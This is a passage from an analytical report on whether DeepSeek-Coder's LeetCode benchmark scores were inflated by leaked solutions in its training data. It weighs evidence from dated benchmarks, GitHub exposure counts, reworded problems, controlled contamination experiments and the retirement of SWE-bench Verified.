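| Kimi-K2-0905 | December 2024 | −0.2 points | No |

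DeepSeek-V3-0324, a later general-purpose model, is the closest relative of DeepSeek-Coder in the table. Its only significant jumps were at April and May 2024, before its stated cutoff. Zhang and Stadie think solutions from that spring's contests may have leaked into its training data without a sharp boundary, but they do not claim to have detected this. GPT-5's negative jump is a reason for caution about the method, because helpful leakage cannot produce one. GPT-5 and its controls must have responded differently to the change in problems.

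These results make it more plausible that LiveCodeBench can reveal leakage, but the same test would be hard to apply to DeepSeek-Coder. Its stated cutoff, February 2023, comes before the first LiveCodeBench problem. Someone could test for an abrupt change at the end of August 2023 instead, but they would be choosing that date because of the drop itself. Problem difficulty would also have to affect the control models' scores about as much as it affects those of a 33B model from 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro is so much stronger that it might solve problems from easy and hard months about equally well.

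Another experiment by Zhang and Stadie addresses the recency explanation. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with news-style articles about forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. One copy's articles included the outcomes, while the other copy received the same articles with the outcomes removed, so its training covered the period without giving any answers.

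One experiment compared forecasting questions that resolved within 90 days before or after the April boundary. The copy of the model that had seen outcomes did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by 0.052 on the Brier scale. For the copy that had not seen outcomes, the difference was 0.012, which could easily be chance. Recent knowledge alone therefore produced no clear jump, which makes recency a less likely explanation for DeepSeek-Coder's sharp fall after August. The experiment tested only one model, and only on forecasting, but recency should matter even less for programming puzzles.

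The jump was also about twice the average benefit of the planted answers, which was 0.024 per question. Most of the planted outcomes were "No", so the model learned to favour "No", which hurt its performance more on the later questions. The size of a drop can therefore be a poor guide to how much leakage raised the earlier scores. This also applies to DeepSeek-Coder, although a bias towards "No" has no obvious equivalent in programming.

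### Public exposure on GitHub

Leakage should also help most on problems whose solutions are easiest to find online. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* found this pattern in GPT-4 on Codeforces problems, but only for problems from before the model's training cutoff. The study counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in relevant GitHub repositories and estimated how that count related to the share of tests a model's program passed, controlling for problem difficulty.

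Among 6,738 problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test. Among the 1,378 later problems, the estimated effect was zero. The intervals around the two estimates do not overlap, but they are probably too narrow, because the analysis used the number of tests passed. A program that fails one test is likely to fail others, so the tests are not independent.

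The other comparisons are less convincing. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the effect fell from 2.5% to 1.4%, and the intervals overlap. On Project Euler, neither model solved any problem from after the cutoff, so the study could not measure whether the GitHub count predicted success on those problems. The study also tested memory more directly by asking the models for problem titles, and found that a problem's presence on GitHub made no difference to whether they could supply its title.

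DeepSeek-Coder has not been tested this way, but such a test could help show whether its higher scores on the July and August contests came from leaked solutions or easier problems. If the problems were easier, the number of copies on GitHub should affect the model's success about as much for those contests as for later ones. If solutions leaked, the effect should be larger for July and August. The test needs the later problems for comparison because programmers may post more solutions to easy problems.

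*Perish or Flourish?* is more relevant than most of this evidence because all 721 of its tasks came from LeetCode, the site DeepSeek used. LeetCode supplies no starter code for Haskell or OCaml, so the researchers had to generate their own, and contestants have little reason to post solutions in those languages. This strengthens the case that leaked solutions caused GPT-4o's drop, which appeared in Java and Scala but not in Haskell or OCaml.

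The study reports an overall Scala score of 38.8% for GPT-4o, which is higher than both its pre-cutoff and post-cutoff Scala scores. Those two scores therefore cannot be averages over all the earlier and all the later tasks, and probably refer to particular periods. The study also describes the OCaml scores as low, but GPT-4o solved 36.2% of the OCaml tasks overall, nearly as many as in Scala. If that figure is right, the OCaml score could have fallen almost as far as the Scala score could, and its stability is better evidence of leakage in the other languages than it first appears.

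If DeepSeek-Coder's scores fell in Python but not in a rarer language, that would suggest leakage, provided that the model could write the rarer language well enough for a fall to show. Guo and colleagues tested the model on the LeetCode problems only in Python, so their scores do not allow this comparison.

### Reworded problems

Rewording problems can separate memorization from difficulty. A model that has memorized a solution may need the original wording or function name to reproduce it, and rewording removes those cues without changing the algorithm. If scores fall on later problems because those problems are harder, they should still fall when all the problems are reworded.

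Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems published between May 2023 and March 2024. They instructed it to change the names, setting and test values but keep the algorithm and difficulty. In one example, a request to find two numbers in an array that add up to a target becomes a request to find two weights with a given total.

They then tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the rewritten problems and found no clear decline over time. GPT-4o is the more informative case, because Jain and colleagues had reported a drop at its cutoff but no drastic change for GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The result fits well with the models having memorized the original wording, and is hard to explain if the later problems were just harder.

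Zhang and colleagues show the scores only in a chart, so the size of the change is uncertain. Rewriting the problems could also shrink the difference between months for reasons unrelated to memorization. If o4-mini garbled some problems or gave wrong expected outputs, even a correct program would fail.

They left out DeepSeek-Coder 33B, which they describe as deprecated by its developer. Anyone can download its weights, so others can still test it even if the developer has stopped serving it. One of the more useful tests would be to rewrite the 180 LeetCode problems and run the model again. If the summer advantage disappeared, memorized wording would be its likely cause. If the advantage remained, easier contests would become a more plausible explanation.

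A flat curve of scores over time would not prove that the training data were clean, because questions drawn from the same kind of source can produce a drop or no drop depending on how they are written. Zhang and colleagues found this with questions based on mathematics and physics papers. When o4-mini turned the papers' theorems into multi-step questions, eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the models' training cutoffs. When the questions instead asked models to fill blanks in the papers' abstracts, scores usually fell after the cutoff. In one set, three models' scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

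They also examined OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, using 40 papers known to be in that data. For each question, they ranked the training documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each document affects a particular answer. The original paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. The rewritten questions usually had no strong link to the papers, even though the model had trained on all of them.

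For DeepSeek-Coder, a flat curve on rewritten problems could mean that solutions were in the training data but no longer helped the model. Scores on the rewritten problems would then be a useful measure of its skill. They would not settle whether the original LeetCode scores were inflated, because Guo and colleagues used the original wording.

### How much each copy adds

The Hubble models show more directly how leakage affects a score, because their developers controlled the exposure. The developers trained models from scratch on text with benchmark questions and answers planted in it, and trained matching models on text without them. The tests covered general knowledge and common-sense reasoning rather than code.

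Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed the published scores. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, one planted copy raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Four copies raised it by 7.5 points, 16 by 20.7, 64 by 38.0 and 256 by 40.3. The clean model's accuracy varied by up to 5.1 points between the groups of questions, so the effects of one and four copies are uncertain. The effects of 16 or more copies are far too large to come from uneven difficulty.

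A leak that let the 33B model solve about six extra problems from July and August would have raised its score on them by about 12 points. In the Hubble model, a gain of that size would take between four and 16 copies of each item, which is a rough guide to how many DeepSeek-Coder might have needed. Popular LeetCode solutions could easily have that many copies on GitHub, although solutions from the most recent contests would have had little time to accumulate them.

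The Hubble experiments are only loosely comparable to DeepSeek-Coder's LeetCode test. A contest solution is longer than a multiple-choice answer, and a small mistake in recalling it can make the program fail. DeepSeek-Coder also trained on four times as much text, which might dilute each copy, but it is a larger model, which should help it memorize. Hubble's 1-billion-parameter model showed large gains only when the developers planted many copies.

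Planting even 256 copies of the multiple-choice questions and answers in the training data raised scores by less than 60 points, the gap between the DeepSeek base model's May and September scores on LiveCodeBench. Leakage could still be the main cause of that gap. Guessing gets many multiple-choice questions right but almost never solves a programming problem, so planted answers have less room to raise a multiple-choice score.

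In the forecasting experiment, leaked material helped most on the hardest questions. With 64 planted articles per question, the average benefit ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. This makes sense because a leaked answer adds little if the model would have been right anyway.

DeepSeek-Coder's results count against a thorough leak of solutions into its training data. The instruction-tuned 33B model solved only four of the benchmark's 44 hard problems. The July and August contests contained about 13 hard problems, so it must have failed on at least nine of them. If the model was trained on their solutions, it mostly failed to reproduce them.

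A partial leak is still possible, because fewer contestants solve the hard problems, so fewer solutions reach GitHub, and those solutions are often longer. In the forecasting experiment, the model also used the planted information less on the hardest questions, even though it gained most there. The low score on hard problems is therefore evidence against near-complete recall of the summer's contests, but not against memorization of some easy and medium solutions.

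### Newer models and benchmarks

More recent results on dated contest problems are mixed. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 322 problems for *InteractBench* in which a program must query a judging program to discover hidden information. They found no sharp change by problem date in the performance of six models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

Li and colleagues' test would easily miss a drop like DeepSeek-Coder's. For each year, they averaged a model's scores over all problems from that year onwards, so August and September 2023 would always fall in the same group. Averaging over all later years also smooths out changes. The problems came from Codeforces, AtCoder and two international competitions, so the test did not measure performance on LeetCode problems.

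Leakage has remained a problem for other code benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, models make changes to real software projects, and developers long used the benchmark to compare leading models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described it as "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized some of the original fixes and could write them out.

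Contamination was only part of the reason: Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) notes that many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. But the reproduced fixes are more direct evidence than anything published about DeepSeek-Coder. If the 33B model, given little more than a problem's title, could write out a distinctive solution posted after a July contest, that would be hard to explain without leakage. Failure would be less informative, because a model can benefit from a solution it can't reproduce.

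In a later post, OpenAI reported that leading models had also improved quickly on the replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to solving 80.3% in eight months. Models became much more capable over the same period, so the rise is not itself evidence of leakage, but it shows how quickly a fixed public benchmark can stop distinguishing between the best models.

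Keeping the test private is an obvious answer, but it solves only part of the problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide contamination into five types, using a broader definition than the one at issue in the DeepSeek-Coder dispute:

- Direct contamination means that the training data contain the test item itself, including a reworded or translated copy.
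- Derivative contamination means that they contain the source from which someone wrote the item.
- Temporal contamination means that they reveal an outcome the model is supposed to predict.
- Distributional contamination means that the item is new but follows a pattern so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- Acquired contamination happens during the test, as when a coding agent finds the fix in a project's version history.

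The suspected leak in DeepSeek-Coder is direct contamination, the only type that Angulo and colleagues think a private test set prevents. If DeepSeek had written 180 new problems and kept them secret, nobody could have posted solutions to them on GitHub. The model could still have solved some by matching them to familiar templates from older contests. To check for that, Angulo and colleagues recommend reporting scores on the original problems and on altered versions that test the same skill.
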